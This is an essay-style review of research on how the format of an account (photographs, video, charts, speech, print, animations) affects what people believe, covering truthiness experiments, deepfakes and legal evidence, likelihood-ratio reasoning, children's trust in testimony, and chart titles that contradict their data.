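In every experiment, the source had at least nine times the effect of the picture, and the picture's effect was never distinguishable from zero. However, the samples were too small to rule out truthiness. Nadarevic and colleagues chose sample sizes to detect moderate effects, while earlier studies found a small average truthiness effect of 0.23 standard deviations. Nadarevic and colleagues also suggest that a strong cue such as the source may have masked the effect of a weak one. If so, pictures might still sway people who see a claim with no source, but would matter less when a source is visible.

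A fourth experiment, in which every headline had a picture, fits less well with the view that content and source decide what people believe. Participants rated repeated headlines from invented outlets as truer than new headlines from real ones, even though having read a headline a few minutes earlier in the same experiment is no evidence for it. Repetition is not a change of format, but its influence is consistent with the ease-based explanation of truthiness. People can therefore give format little weight and still be swayed by something other than evidence.

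In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) gave 996 Dutch adults an article, attributed to an invented professor, about the climate benefits of replacing garden tiles with plants. Some readers saw a bar chart of how much greener gardens would change temperatures in five Dutch cities, and others saw a stock photograph of a garden feature. The researchers expected the chart to make the professor seem more credible, but found no significant difference. Readers did find him more credible on average when he urged them to remove their tiles than when he wrote neutrally.

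The chart had the advantage of containing data, so it is more striking that it did no better than the photograph. That result may not extend beyond topics like this one, which van Sebille and colleagues chose partly because it was relatively uncontroversial. Every reader also saw a picture, so the study doesn't show whether having one helps. And it measured opinions of the professor, but a reader might learn from his chart without thinking more highly of him.

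### Persuasion by AI systems in text

An early experiment on AI answers fits the same pattern. In *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023) showed people text in a ChatGPT-style window, on a Wikipedia-style page or in a plain layout, and people rated its credibility similarly in all three. The result is now mainly of historical interest, because ChatGPT was less than a year old at the time and people had little experience of how often it was wrong. A Wikipedia-style page also suggests a different source from a chatbot window, so the similar ratings are evidence against an effect of apparent source as well as format.

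More recently, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters did, and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The systems communicated only in text, without a face, a voice or a chart, so an explanation of their success should start with what they wrote. The length of their messages may have contributed, as it may have for the AI advisers that Jones and colleagues tested.

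Hackenburg and colleagues did not vary format, so their finding cannot show that format makes no difference. A spoken version of the same arguments might have persuaded more or fewer people. The fact that people were persuaded also does not show that their beliefs became more accurate.

A proper test would resemble the one by Wittenberg and colleagues, delivering the same words as text, as speech and through an animated face. This is simple for a fixed message but difficult for a conversation. People may ask different questions aloud than they would type, and the system's answers would then differ too, so the experiment would no longer compare formats alone. Fixing the script would keep the content the same but remove much of what makes a conversation persuasive.

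### Averages and disputed claims

The best objection to this view is that an average can hide large effects of format on the claims where they matter most. If people already know enough to judge most claims in an experiment, a picture will have little effect on average, even if it strongly affects how they judge the few claims they are unsure about. Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out. Suppose a photograph raises support for a policy by ten points among its supporters and lowers it by ten among an equal number of opponents. The average change is zero, although the photograph has moved the two groups 20 points further apart.

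Some evidence suggests that pictures can divide people in this way. Sissa Medialab's *GMO pictures may reinforce existing views, deepening the divide* (2026), a press release about an experiment, reports that images of genetically modified organisms tended to strengthen the attitudes people already held. Opinions on genetically modified organisms are far more divided than opinions on garden tiles.

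The experiments described above partly answer this view. Wittenberg and colleagues used advertisements about some of the most divisive issues in American politics, and the advantage of video was about the same for people of different parties and with different levels of political knowledge. If a few unusual clips were responsible for the average effect, those clips should have shown large effects on agreement, but no single message did. These checks are imperfect because the statistical method pulled the estimate for each message slightly towards the average, and the comparison of parties could miss effects that ran in opposite directions for different advertisements.

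Uncertainty about a claim does not seem to be enough to make pictures persuasive either. For their third experiment, Nadarevic and colleagues chose headlines that people in a trial run had rated as neither clearly true nor clearly false. Pictures still had no detectable effect, although with 64 participants the experiment could have missed a small one.

The reply is more convincing for opinions than for disputed events. Participants who saw Sanders call for free college had little reason to doubt that he had, since he is well known for that position. They also saw only one version of each message. If someone had only a video or a written report to judge whether an unknown official took a bribe, the effect of format on their belief could be much larger than 0.26 standard deviations, or it could disappear if they suspected the video was fake.

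## The view that format tells us how an account was made

A video of an official taking a bribe may deserve more belief than a written report of it, even when the report describes everything on screen. Anyone can write that an official took money, but until recently few people could produce a convincing film of it unless it had happened. A format can therefore be evidence of how an account was made, and people who trust some formats more than others may be reasoning well. They are wrong only if they trust a format more or less than the way it is made warrants, or don't adjust when that changes.

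### Photographs as traces

*Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (Rini, 2020) uses two pictures of Queen Victoria's dog Looty to explain how photographs differ from handmade pictures. Friedrich Wilhelm Keyl painted Looty in 1861, and William Bambridge photographed her in 1865. According to the philosopher Kendall Walton's 1984 theory, someone who looks at the photograph literally sees Looty, while someone who looks at the painting sees only Keyl's representation of her. Seeing Looty in the photograph is much like seeing a distant ship through a telescope, on this theory.

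Many philosophers find it odd to say that anyone can now see a dog that died in the nineteenth century, and Walton was not making a point about evidence. The argument here needs only the weaker claim that light from Looty fixed the pattern in Bambridge's photograph, whatever he believed about her, whereas Keyl's painting depended on what he noticed and chose to paint. A photograph is in this sense a trace, a mark that its subject leaves behind, like a footprint, while a painting is closer to testimony. Rini once felt that a painting of a ruined temple in Sicily looked wrong, but couldn't explain why until a photograph showed that nobody could see the temple from the angle the artist had painted.

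*Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (Habgood-Coote, 2023) describes two consequences of this contrast, although it rejects the conclusion Rini draws from it. A painter can simply add a figure to a scene, but a photographer has to change the scene itself, for example by asking people to pose. A photograph can also reveal something the photographer never noticed, such as a stranger pulling a face in the background, whereas a witness can report only what she noticed. Photographers can still mislead in many ways. For example, leaving one guest outside the frame may convince viewers that he missed the party.

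Hyska, in *The politics of past and future*, describes the same contrast from the communicator's side, as the difference between showing and telling. A woman who tells a friend that her brother has red hair relies on the friend's trust in her. If she draws him with red hair, she is still telling, because she could have picked up any pencil. If she hands over a photograph, she expects it to convince the friend whether or not the friend trusts her. Hyska argues that people can show something only with material that their audience thinks they could not easily have fabricated. People may therefore no longer be able to show something with a genuine photograph once their audience believes that such pictures are easy to fake.

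### How much a photograph should change a belief

How much a photograph should change belief in a claim depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the photograph would appear if the claim were true divided by the probability that it would appear if the claim were false; if the ratio is 1, the belief should stay the same.

In an invented example, residents dispute whether a lorry hit a parked car on Mill Lane last night. Before seeing any evidence, a reader thinks a collision is as likely as not, so her prior odds are 1 to 1. She then sees a photograph that appears to show the collision. She thinks such a photograph would turn up with probability 0.5 if the collision had happened and 0.005 if it had not. The second figure covers both fakes and real photographs of other collisions with the wrong caption. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.005 = 100.

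A woman who lives on the lane says that there was no collision. Suppose she is four times as likely to say this if nothing happened as she is if something did, so her denial counts 4 to 1 against the collision. To combine the evidence, the reader multiplies:

final odds = prior odds × ratio for the photograph × ratio for the denial = 1 × 100 × ¼ = 25

Odds of 25 to 1 are a probability of 25/26, or about 96%. The multiplication is valid only if the two items are independent, meaning that once we know whether the collision happened, seeing the photograph doesn't change what we expect the witness to say. The items would not be independent if somebody had faked the photograph and bribed the witness.

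If easily made fakes raise the smaller probability from 0.005 to 0.1, the ratio for the photograph falls to 5, the final odds fall to 1.25, and the probability of a collision falls to about 56%. The table shows these results and two others.

| Chance of such a photograph if no collision happened | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a collision, from the photograph alone | Probability after the witness's denial |
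|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 100 | 99% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 83% | 56% |
| 0.125 | 4 | 80% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 20% |

The photograph may well be genuine and need not have changed. It loses most of its force because the ratio's denominator is very small, so even fairly uncommon fakes can lower the ratio a lot. At 0.125 the photograph and the witness's denial cancel out, and at 0.5 the photograph is no longer evidence, which leaves only the denial.

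Fakes weaken the evidence from a missing picture much less. On the original figures, the lack of a photograph counts about 2 to 1 against the collision (0.995 ÷ 0.5), and it still counts 1.8 to 1 against it when fakes are easy to make. So people could reasonably stop treating a picture as proof but remain suspicious when nobody has a picture of something that supposedly happened in a crowded street.

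The ratio also depends on the claim. The photograph of cars queuing down Mill Lane is weak evidence about average traffic, because a quieter lane can still have a queue at the end of the school day. If the probability of somebody posting such a picture were 0.8 when traffic had not fallen and 0.6 when it had, the ratio would be only about 1.3.

### What cheap fakes take away

The philosopher Don Fallis's account of video closely matches this calculation. *Deepest Fakes* (Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky, 2026) explains that, on his account, an item carries information about an event if it is more likely to appear when the event happened than when it did not, and the greater the difference, the more information it carries. Deepfakes, which are recordings made or altered with AI, make it more likely that a convincing video will exist of something that never happened. All videos then carry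 less information, including genuine ones. The loss also depends on the viewer, since someone who can recognise fakes will still learn more from videos than someone who can't.

Fallis sees this loss as a matter of degree. Rini fears a more general loss because she thinks recordings support people's trust in each other's word, sometimes by exposing a false statement. For example, President Richard Nixon spent months in 1974 denying any foreknowledge of the Watergate cover-up. He then turned over a June 1972 tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's investigation, and he resigned within weeks.

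More often, Rini argues, recordings support testimony without anyone playing them. People who describe a public event know that a phone or security camera may have captured it, which gives them a reason to be honest and careful. After President Donald Trump dismissed the FBI director James Comey in 2017, he hinted that he might have tapes of their conversations. Trump later admitted that he had none, but many observers found Comey more credible because he had spoken while knowing that tapes might emerge. Rini calls recordings an "epistemic backstop" for this reason.

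Deepfakes threaten both functions. A politician can dismiss an incriminating tape as a fake, and the public can no longer be sure he is wrong. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this advantage the "liar's dividend". Rini expects that a series of such disputes would turn recordings into one more kind of testimony, only as reliable as the reputation of whoever made them. Recordings could then no longer settle disagreements between witnesses, and people would have less reason to tell the truth about public events.

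One objection is that people still trust each other's word, even though they have known for decades that anyone with the right software can alter a photograph. Rini replies that video might be different because it feels more like reality than a still picture does, and because machine learning allows fakers to flood the public with false versions of an event. Rini adds that people use video to check doubtful photographs, but may have nothing left to check the videos against.

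Her most interesting reason is how quickly fakers could answer a challenge. In 2016, Trump's campaign denied that its manager, Corey Lewandowski, had grabbed a reporter, and argued that none of the more than 100 cameras and reporters present had captured it. Reporters then found two videos, from different angles, that showed him doing it. The second video strongly confirmed the first because hardly anyone could have faked a matching one so quickly. If a faker can produce as many angles as people ask for, a second video will add little to the first.

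Rini relies on examples. She suspects that people have lied less since recording became common but offers no figures, and she describes her predictions as speculative. Early court cases give her little support. In *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence*, Jenkins, Lamers James and Hausknecht report only a few cases in which somebody tried to benefit from the liar's dividend. All the attempts failed, and none were made in proceedings over mass atrocities. They think the tactic may yet become popular. Courts are also a poor guide to politics, where a denial may only have to satisfy supporters who already want to believe it.

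### The practices behind a picture

Habgood-Coote thinks the contrast between photographs and testimony overlooks a third possibility, that a viewer relies on many people at once rather than on her own eyes or one other person's word. He takes this idea from Sanford Goldberg's work on instruments. Somebody who reads a thermometer depends on the people who design, make and maintain thermometers, although she is not taking any particular person's word for the temperature. If they work carelessly, her belief is unjustified even when the reading happens to be right.

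On this account, anyone who trusts a photograph relies on the people who make cameras and who take, edit and publish pictures, and on the rules they follow. Their choices can mislead even when nobody intends to deceive. Until the 1980s, for example, manufacturers designed film to reproduce white skin accurately, and printers checked their colours against reference cards that showed pale-skinned women. As a result, dark-skinned faces often disappeared into shadow.

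Trust in photographs survived widespread manipulation in the nineteenth century, which suggests that it did not rest only on how cameras work. Photographers routinely combined one negative of the land with another of the sky, because early materials could not capture both well. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who used multiple exposures to make "spirit photographs", the *New York World* asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" Two years later Eugène Appert sold faked pictures of atrocities by supporters of the Paris Commune, the city's short-lived revolutionary government. He posed actors, replaced their heads with those of real Communards and pasted the figures onto street scenes. In 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote that "Everybody 'fakes'".

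Habgood-Coote follows the historian Andie Tucher in explaining how news photographs became more trustworthy. By the late 1890s, journalists defined their profession by its commitment to facts, and "fake" had changed from a neutral name for a technique into an insult. Newspaper photographers then made the same commitment and used the insult against colleagues who manipulated their pictures. Faking remained possible, but it could now damage a career. Habgood-Coote concludes that deepfakes make an imperfect practice somewhat worse. Anyone who thinks deepfakes make knowledge from video impossible would have to say the same about photographs for much of their history.

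He is right that faking was common long before AI and that professional rules helped reduce it. But his history doesn't show that people in the 1880s were justified in believing photographs, and the rules took decades to develop. Fakes that take seconds to make could do considerable harm before new rules are established.

Mechanism and practice are also less opposed than the debate suggests, because both affect the probability of a false photograph. In the invented example, that probability was low partly because faking a photograph of a collision took skill and partly because a faker risked punishment. AI may remove the need for skill but leave the risk of punishment. A newspaper that checks its pictures and dismisses fakers might keep the probability at 0.005 for the photographs it publishes, even as the probability for photographs in general rises to 0.1. Readers could then go on trusting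 that newspaper's pictures almost completely, but their trust would depend on knowing a picture's source rather than on its format.

Habgood-Coote also doubts that recordings are needed to keep witnesses honest, since witnesses can check one another. Independent witnesses can together provide stronger evidence than a photograph. If three witnesses each supported a claim with a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1, their combined ratio would be 64 to 1, compared with 5 to 1 for a photograph. But real witnesses often talk to each other or share an interest in the outcome, and their agreement is then much weaker evidence.

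### Photographs and fakes in court

American courts have long disagreed about whether a photograph is evidence in its own right. *Deepfakes, Photographs, and Trust in Evidence* (Cheng, 2026) describes two approaches. The older one, which courts still use, treats a photograph as "pictorial testimony" that illustrates what a witness describes, as a diagram would. The witness must first confirm that the photograph is accurate. Surveillance cameras made this rule hard to apply because they often record events that nobody saw. Courts therefore developed the "silent witness" theory, which lets them admit a recording if the process that produced it was reliable enough.

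Cheng thinks the older approach was backwards while fakes were rare, because the photograph was usually the better evidence and gave jurors a reason to believe the witness. But if fakes became free to make and nearly impossible to detect, an image might have no value without a person to vouch for it, and the older approach would be right.

He doesn't think courts need new rules, because he expects people to adjust their "base rates" of trust, the share of items of a given kind they assume is genuine. Most people accept banknotes without examining them because forgeries are rare, but are more careful with a stranger's word. In the invented example, if all photographs of real collisions are genuine, the base rate falls from 99% to 83% when fakes become easy to make.

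Documents have gone through a similar change. Cheng notes that printed letterhead was once harder to forge than handwriting because printing equipment was expensive, but that the reverse is now true. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel wrote in 2026 that text, too, was evidence of the work behind it. A long report with consistent figures and relevant references used to suggest that somebody had spent days on it. If software can produce an equally polished report without anyone doing the research, the likelihood ratio for polish as evidence of research is much closer to 1.

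Diamantis and colleagues consider a worse case than most writers do, in which "deepest fakes" cost nothing to make and no examination of the recording alone can distinguish them from genuine ones. Cameras that digitally sign their recordings would not solve the problem, because someone could use one to film a screen playing a fake. Fakes would probably be especially common in trials, where both sides badly want to win. A fake would differ from a genuine recording only in whether the event had happened, which is the question the recording was supposed to answer.

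Diamantis and colleagues nevertheless believe that courts would cope, because they have always had to deal with liars. Judges once barred many witnesses who had an obvious reason to lie, including defendants and their spouses. British and American legislators began to remove these bans in the 1840s, and jurors now hear such witnesses and weigh their motives against the other evidence. Diamantis and colleagues want jurors to treat recordings the same way. They doubt that Habgood-Coote's professional rules could help in a trial, since most litigants are not professional photographers and a rule against undetectable fakes is hard to enforce. But their definition of an undetectable fake covers only what an expert can learn from the recording itself. An accomplice's confession or a second witness could still expose a faker, so the threat of punishment would weaken but not disappear.

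Both articles rely heavily on jurors' judgment, which may not be good enough. Cheng notes that people can't detect lies from a speaker's demeanour, and Diamantis and colleagues acknowledge that people are poor at spotting lies in general. Trials have long continued despite lying witnesses, but that doesn't show they reach the truth as often as they would with better evidence. In the table, once the photograph is worthless, one witness's word lowers the probability of a collision to 20%. If she is lying, the jury no longer has a reliable photograph to expose her.

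Cheng is more worried about polarisation than about deepfakes. Jurors who distrust each other's preferred sources might start from very different base rates and be unable to agree on the facts. Convincing fakes could make this worse, because a recording everyone accepts is one of the few things that can settle an argument between people who trust different witnesses.

### Whether people ask how an account came about

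These arguments concern what people should believe. If people do in fact treat the process behind an account as evidence, changing that process should change their beliefs even when the claim stays the same. Mahr and Csibra (2021) tested this in *The effect of source claims on statement believability and speaker accountability*, using statements that began with phrases such as "I saw that" or "Somebody told me that". In the first of three experiments, participants read contradictory statements by two speakers about the same past event. They judged how much they believed the statements and how responsible each speaker would be if her statement turned out to be false.

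Other things being equal, people believed a statement more when the speaker claimed to have seen the event than when she claimed to have heard about it. When a speaker described a specific event without giving a source, people commonly assumed that she had seen it. Some evidence about inference comes from an experiment, cited by Mahr and Csibra, in which Bulgarian children aged six to nine judged that someone would be more likely to believe a statement based on seeing than one based on inference or hearsay. At least a quarter of recorded languages have grammatical markers that distinguish such sources.

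People may reason that information becomes less accurate as it passes from one person to another, but the experiments suggest that responsibility matters too. Participants held speakers more responsible for a false statement when they claimed to have seen the event than when they claimed to have heard about it. Mahr and Csibra infer that "I saw it" works partly as a commitment, because the speaker can't later blame somebody else. The risk of blame should discourage people from saying it falsely, which would raise the statement's likelihood ratio. A listener may therefore believe an eyewitness more both because she could see the event and because she risks blame if her account is false.

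Mock jurors' reactions to a video suggest something similar. The TRUE project, whose members include Jenkins and colleagues, studies trust in recordings that ordinary people make and courts later use. In September 2023 the project filmed a fictional criminal trial involving a real video of an airstrike in Yemen, showed it to mock jurors and transcribed their deliberations. Jurors generally accepted the video as authentic because they trusted the expert witnesses. They did not focus on deepfakes and were more concerned that the person who made the video was not available to testify.

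This concern makes sense even when a video is genuine. A real recording can circulate with the wrong date or place, and the person who filmed it can explain where she was standing and what happened before she pressed record. The jurors' reaction also suggests that they did not think the camera's mechanism was enough and wanted to know about the people behind the recording, as we would expect from Habgood-Coote's account. But experts had vouched for this video, so jurors had little reason to discuss deepfakes, and convincing fakes were harder to make in 2023 than they are now.

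When people do become suspicious, they may not direct their suspicion well. In a separate experiment, Jenkins and colleagues gave people feedback on their attempts to identify deepfakes. The feedback made them more inclined to suspect later videos but did not make them more accurate. In signal detection terms, it changed their criterion without improving their sensitivity. Cheng's adjustment of base rates could fail in the same way if people started to distrust all videos equally, including those from sources with good reasons not to fake them.

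Earlier experiments on format also give mixed evidence on whether people reason this way. The political videos Wittenberg and colleagues tested mainly affected the belief for which video is better evidence, but in the truthiness experiments, even pictures that were no evidence for or against a claim made people more likely to accept it.

Neither set of experiments varied what people knew about how easy the picture was to make. A researcher could do this by showing everyone the same photograph and telling half of them that software can produce one like it in seconds. If people reason as they should on this view, that half should be less confident that the event it shows happened. They should regain most of their confidence if they learn that the photograph comes from a newspaper that checks its pictures. Experiments that label images as AI-made come close to the first part of this test.

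## Which account people accept when formats disagree

In most of the experiments described so far, people saw one account at a time. Someone following the dispute about Mill Lane sees several, and if she believes the council's chart, she has to explain away the photograph of queuing cars. Format might matter more when accounts conflict, because she has to choose between them, or less, because the conflict could make her examine the evidence behind each one more closely. Psychologists have run the simplest experiments on conflicting accounts with young children, who see one thing happen and hear an adult say another.

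### What children see and what adults tell them

Ma and Ganea (2010), in *Dealing with conflicting information*, had children watch an adult hide a toy in one place and then say it was somewhere else. Four- and five-year-olds looked where they had seen the toy go, but most three-year-olds looked where the adult said it was.

The three-year-olds trusted what they had seen over what the adult told them if they had already found a toy by relying on their own eyes, or if the adult had been unreliable once before. Their preference for the spoken account looks like a starting assumption that a little experience can correct.

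Toddlers seem to grow more trusting of what adults say before they become selective about it. Blake, Ganea and Harris (2012) describe experiments in which an adult told toddlers that an object had changed places. The 23-month-olds searched where they had last seen it, while the 30-month-olds searched where the adult said it was. The older toddlers' choice was sensible, because objects move and the adult's information was more recent than their own. But Jaswal (2010), in *Believing What You're Told*, reports that 30-month-olds also repeatedly trusted an adult's word over an event they had just seen, even when they had an incentive not to.

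In *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony*, Jaswal and three of his students tested whether children believe adults however they convey information, or believe speech in particular. They gave three-year-olds the same false information in two formats. An adult hid a sticker under one of two coloured cups. She told some children that the sticker was under the empty cup, and for the others she silently placed an arrow on that cup. Each child played eight rounds.

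All the children searched in the wrong place at first. Those who saw the arrow soon caught on, and found the sticker in about five of the eight rounds on average. Live Science's *The Best Way to Lie to a 3-Year-Old* reports that those who heard the false claim found it an average of 1.4 times. Medical Xpress' *Young children are especially trusting of things they're told* (2010) reports that nine of the 16 children who heard the claim never found the sticker, although by the last round the adult had misled them seven times in a row. In another experiment, Jaswal and colleagues found that a deceptive speaker misled children more when they could see her as well as hear her. Seeing her presumably gave them no extra evidence about the sticker, so the difference may be due to format, or to the pressure a visible person puts on a small child.

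The difference between speech and the arrow may have less to do with trust than it seems. A child misled by an arrow can stop trusting the adult, or keep trusting her and decide that he misread the arrow. *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals* raises this second possibility, and describes a similar game in which three-year-olds followed a misleading pointing finger for longer than a misleading marker. A child who came to think that the arrow means "not this one" would find the sticker every time without becoming suspicious of anybody. He could not reinterpret the sentence "It's under the yellow cup" in the same way.

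Children can also go along with a claim they don't believe. *The Quest for Truth* describes research in which some children tested an adult's surprising claim and found it was false. Between 29% and 43% of these children, depending on the experimenter, still endorsed it. This is less of a problem in the sticker game than it would be with a question, because a child who searched under the wrong cup just to be polite would lose a sticker.

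### A confident adult against a few observations

A child who watches an adult hide a toy knows where it is, but in most disputes each side has some evidence and neither has proof. Bridgers, Buchsbaum and colleagues (2015) gave four- and five-year-olds a problem more like these disputes in *Children's Causal Inferences From Conflicting Testimony and Observations*.

The children saw a machine that could light up and play music when someone put a block on it. An adult told them that one of two blocks almost always made it go and the other almost never did. She told some children she had played with the blocks a lot, and admitted to others that she was guessing. She then left, and a second adult tried both blocks. The recommended block worked on two of six attempts, and the other on two of three. In a further experiment, the recommended block failed all six times and the other worked all six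 times. A comparison group saw no attempts.

The table shows how many children chose the recommended block. Children in the comparison group chose a block to put on the machine, while the other children said which block was better.

| What the children saw | Adult who claimed to know | Adult who was guessing |
|---|---|---|
| No attempts | 16 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| Recommended block 2 of 6, other block 2 of 3 | 10 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
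| Recommended block 0 of 6, other block 6 of 6 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

These children gave weight to both what the adult said and what they saw themselves. When they saw the same mixed results, about half sided with a confident adult and hardly any sided with one who was guessing.

A rough calculation suggests that their answers were reasonable. Suppose the better block works 60% of the time and the worse one 40%. Each attempt shifts the odds between the blocks by a factor of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. In the mixed results, six attempts count against the recommended block and three count for it, so the likelihood ratio is 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1 against it. The adult's recommendation would roughly cancel that out if it favored the block by three or four to one. In the one-sided results, all twelve attempts count against the block, so the ratio is 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1, and her recommendation makes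 little difference. The 60% and 40% are invented, but the one-sided results are much stronger evidence under any similar assumption.

The children also remembered that the adult had been wrong. When she later claimed to know about two new blocks, 21 of the 38 children who had seen the mixed results followed her advice, compared with all 16 who had heard an adult claim to know and had seen nothing to contradict her. But they trusted her equally whether she had been confidently wrong earlier or had admitted to guessing. The adult who admitted to guessing had a better idea of what she knew, so her later claim to know deserved more trust. The children seem to have kept track of whether she was right without noticing how well her confidence matched her knowledge. With fewer than 20 children in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

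### Print against speech

In *Reading to Learn* (Robinson, Einav and Fox, 2013), young children who had begun to read accepted surprising names for things more readily from print than from speech alone. Children who couldn't yet read gave print no special weight.

In *To the Letter*, Corriveau and colleagues (2014) had two puppets give children conflicting instructions for working an unfamiliar device. One puppet spoke its instructions, and the other read them from a text. Early readers tended to follow the instructions from the text, but children who couldn't read showed no such preference.

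The children heard both sets of instructions aloud, so early readers did not prefer the puppet with the text simply because its instructions were easier to take in. They cared where the words came from. This makes it hard to say whether format or source persuaded them, since written words usually have an author other than the person reading them aloud. A child who has found that school books are usually right has some reason for this preference, but trusting words because they are printed will mislead her when she starts reading things that nobody has checked.

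### Seeing an event and seeing a picture of it

The experiments with toys and blocks don't support the conclusion that people over four believe pictures more than words. A four-year-old who watches an adult hide a toy sees the event itself. She knows when and where it happened, nobody has chosen the moment or the angle for her, and she can look in the hiding place. Someone who sees a photograph of the same scene has to rely on other people for most of this.

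Asking is sometimes better than looking. An eel looks like a snake, for example, but a child who trusts an adult can learn that it is a fish. Bridgers and colleagues cite research in which children were more willing to accept testimony that contradicted their own perception when they believed appearances might be misleading. The older children in the toy experiment had no reason to doubt what they saw. To find out how children rank pictures against words, an experimenter would have to show them the hiding on a screen and leave them unsure whether the video showed the current game.

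### Titles that contradict their charts

Adults often meet two conflicting accounts in a single item, such as a chart whose title doesn't match its data. Kong, Liu and Karahalios (2018) first tested a mild version of this in *Frames and Slants in Titles of Visualizations on Controversial Topics*. They showed two charts to 104 Americans. One chart showed that over about 50 years the US military budget had tended to rise in inflation-adjusted dollars but had fallen as a share of the economy. Some people saw a title about the rise and others saw one about the fall. The other chart, about Syrian refugees, also had two possible titles.

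The participants later wrote down the main message of each chart from memory. Of the 101 answers that favored one side, 77 favored the title's. About a third of the participants said they couldn't remember either title, though many of them had just given a title's content as the chart's message. One wrote that "the title was not important enough to save to memory. graph more important", after repeating the title's claim almost exactly.

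Each of those titles at least described something in the chart. Kong, Liu and Karahalios (2019) tested larger mismatches in *Trust and Recall of Information across Varying Degrees of Title-Visualization Misalignment*. Each person saw two charts. For 100 people, the charts showed the data behind the title in pale grey dots and the opposing data in a dark, solid colour. For another 100, the charts left out the data behind the title. For example, a title about a steady decrease in military spending might appear above a single line that mostly rose.

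| Main message people recalled | Title's data faint | Title's data missing |
|---|---|---|
| Only the general topic | 105 | 93 |
| The title's message | 68 | 64 |
| The chart's message | 27 | 41 |

Many people remembered only the chart's topic. Among those who recalled a definite message, 72% gave the title's message when the data supporting it was faint, and 61% still did when that data was missing.

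When the same people rated the credibility of the data, the chart and the title separately, they rated the data highest and the title lowest. Yet they were most likely to take away the title's message. This resembles the gap between trust and reliance that Spillner and colleagues found with AI predictions. A reader may think charts are more trustworthy than headlines and still take away the headline's message, because that message is already in words.

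Participants reacted to the larger mismatch, in which the data supporting the title was missing. They rated these titles about 0.7 points less credible on a seven-point scale, and the share of answers that called the title appropriate fell from 79% to 60%. Even so, between 72% and 87% called the information as a whole neutral, most often because it consisted of facts and statistics. For the chart about refugees, people were more likely to see bias when they disagreed with the title, which suggests that disagreement made them more watchful than the mismatch did.

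The recall results are limited evidence of which account people believed, for two reasons. First, the titles and charts did not strictly contradict each other. A budget can rise in dollars while it falls as a share of the economy, so someone could correctly believe both. Second, Kong and colleagues asked people for the main message, which is what a title is meant to state, so an answer that matched the title may show what people thought the designer meant rather than what they believed. Titles also don't affect memory consistently. In *Effects of title wording on memory of trends in line graphs*, stronger wording changed how people remembered a trend in some experiments but not in others.

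In *Evaluating the Effect of Enhanced Text-Visualization Integration on Combating Misinformation* (Zheng and Ma, 2022), 222 participants read three short articles, each with a chart. One article claimed that COVID-19 infections in Brazil were falling, but its line chart showed them rising. The other two had deceptive charts, one with an upside-down axis and one with an axis that did not start at zero. Depending on the article and its layout, 62% to 86% of readers missed the problem.

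As in Kong and colleagues' study, readers of the article about Brazil rated the chart more credible than the text, with medians of 5.20 and 5.00 out of 7. The difference was small and did not appear for the two articles with deceptive charts. Zheng and Ma did not test the more surprising half of the earlier result, because they did not compare how often people recalled the text's message and the chart's. One participant's comment does fit that result. He or she had noticed the mismatch but "assumed the text was correct and the chart had been printed wrong". The most common reason people gave for missing a problem was that they had been looking at something else.

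Zheng and Ma also tried two layouts that tie the text more closely to the chart. One added notes with arrows pointing to the relevant parts of the chart, and the other linked sentences to the chart, so that moving the cursor over a sentence highlighted the matching part. Both layouts lowered the text's average credibility rating, from 5.14 to 4.77 with the notes and 4.89 with the links. Because every article contained an error, the lower ratings could mean that readers had become better at spotting errors or just more suspicious. The evidence for better error-spotting is stronger for the links, because readers who had them were also more aware of the specific errors. Without accurate articles for comparison, the study can't show whether the links also made people doubt accurate text.

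### Animations of a disputed death

Lawyers sometimes show jurors an animation of an event that no camera recorded. Kassin and Dunn (1997), in *Computer-Animated Displays and the Jury*, tested the effect of such animations when they fit the physical evidence and when they don't. Mock jurors watched a trial in which the two sides disagreed about whether a man who fell to his death from a building had slipped or jumped. In one version, the body had landed 5 to 10 feet from the building, which pointed to a slip. In another, it had landed 20 to 25 feet away, which pointed to a jump. Some jurors only heard testimony about the fall, and others also saw an animation.

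Jurors' judgments agreed with the physical evidence more often after a neutral animation of the fall than after spoken testimony alone. They went against the physical evidence more often when each side showed an animation of its own theory.

The same format therefore made judgments better in one case and worse in the other. A neutral animation probably helped because most people can't easily picture how somebody who landed 20 feet from the foot of a building left the roof. A partisan animation shows a man slipping because a lawyer asked for it. The lawyer would have asked for the same animation if the man had jumped, so its likelihood ratio is about 1. In Rini's terms, it is closer to the painting of Looty than to the photograph, but it moves like a recording, and some jurors seem to have given it as much weight as one. Animation was also a novelty in courtrooms in 1997, and jurors who have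 grown up with it may be less influenced by it.

### Eyewitnesses on paper, in sound and on video

*Persuasiveness and Sensitivity to Witnessing Conditions Depend on How Testimony is Presented* (2021) reports an experiment in which people gave verdicts in a case with a single eyewitness. They received her testimony as a video, an audio recording, a transcript or a written summary. The experimenters also varied how good the conditions were when she witnessed the event.

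The share of guilty verdicts was about the same in every format when conditions had been relatively good, but when they had been relatively poor, people who watched or listened to the witness convicted more often than people who read her words.

This is a failure of discrimination, as some invented figures show. Suppose 60% of readers convict when the witness had a good view and 30% when she had a poor one, while among viewers of the video the figures are 60% and 50%. The conviction rate is the same for strong testimony but higher for weak testimony, so the gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to 10. If we treat verdicts on strong and weak testimony as H and F in the earlier formula, sensitivity (d′) falls from about 0.78 to 0.25. If the video had made people readier to convict in general, convictions would have risen in both cases.

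None of the participants could know whether the defendant was guilty, so the experiment doesn't show that viewers reached more wrong verdicts. But a witness who had a poor view is more likely to be mistaken, and a juror who wants the truth should care about that whatever format the testimony comes in.

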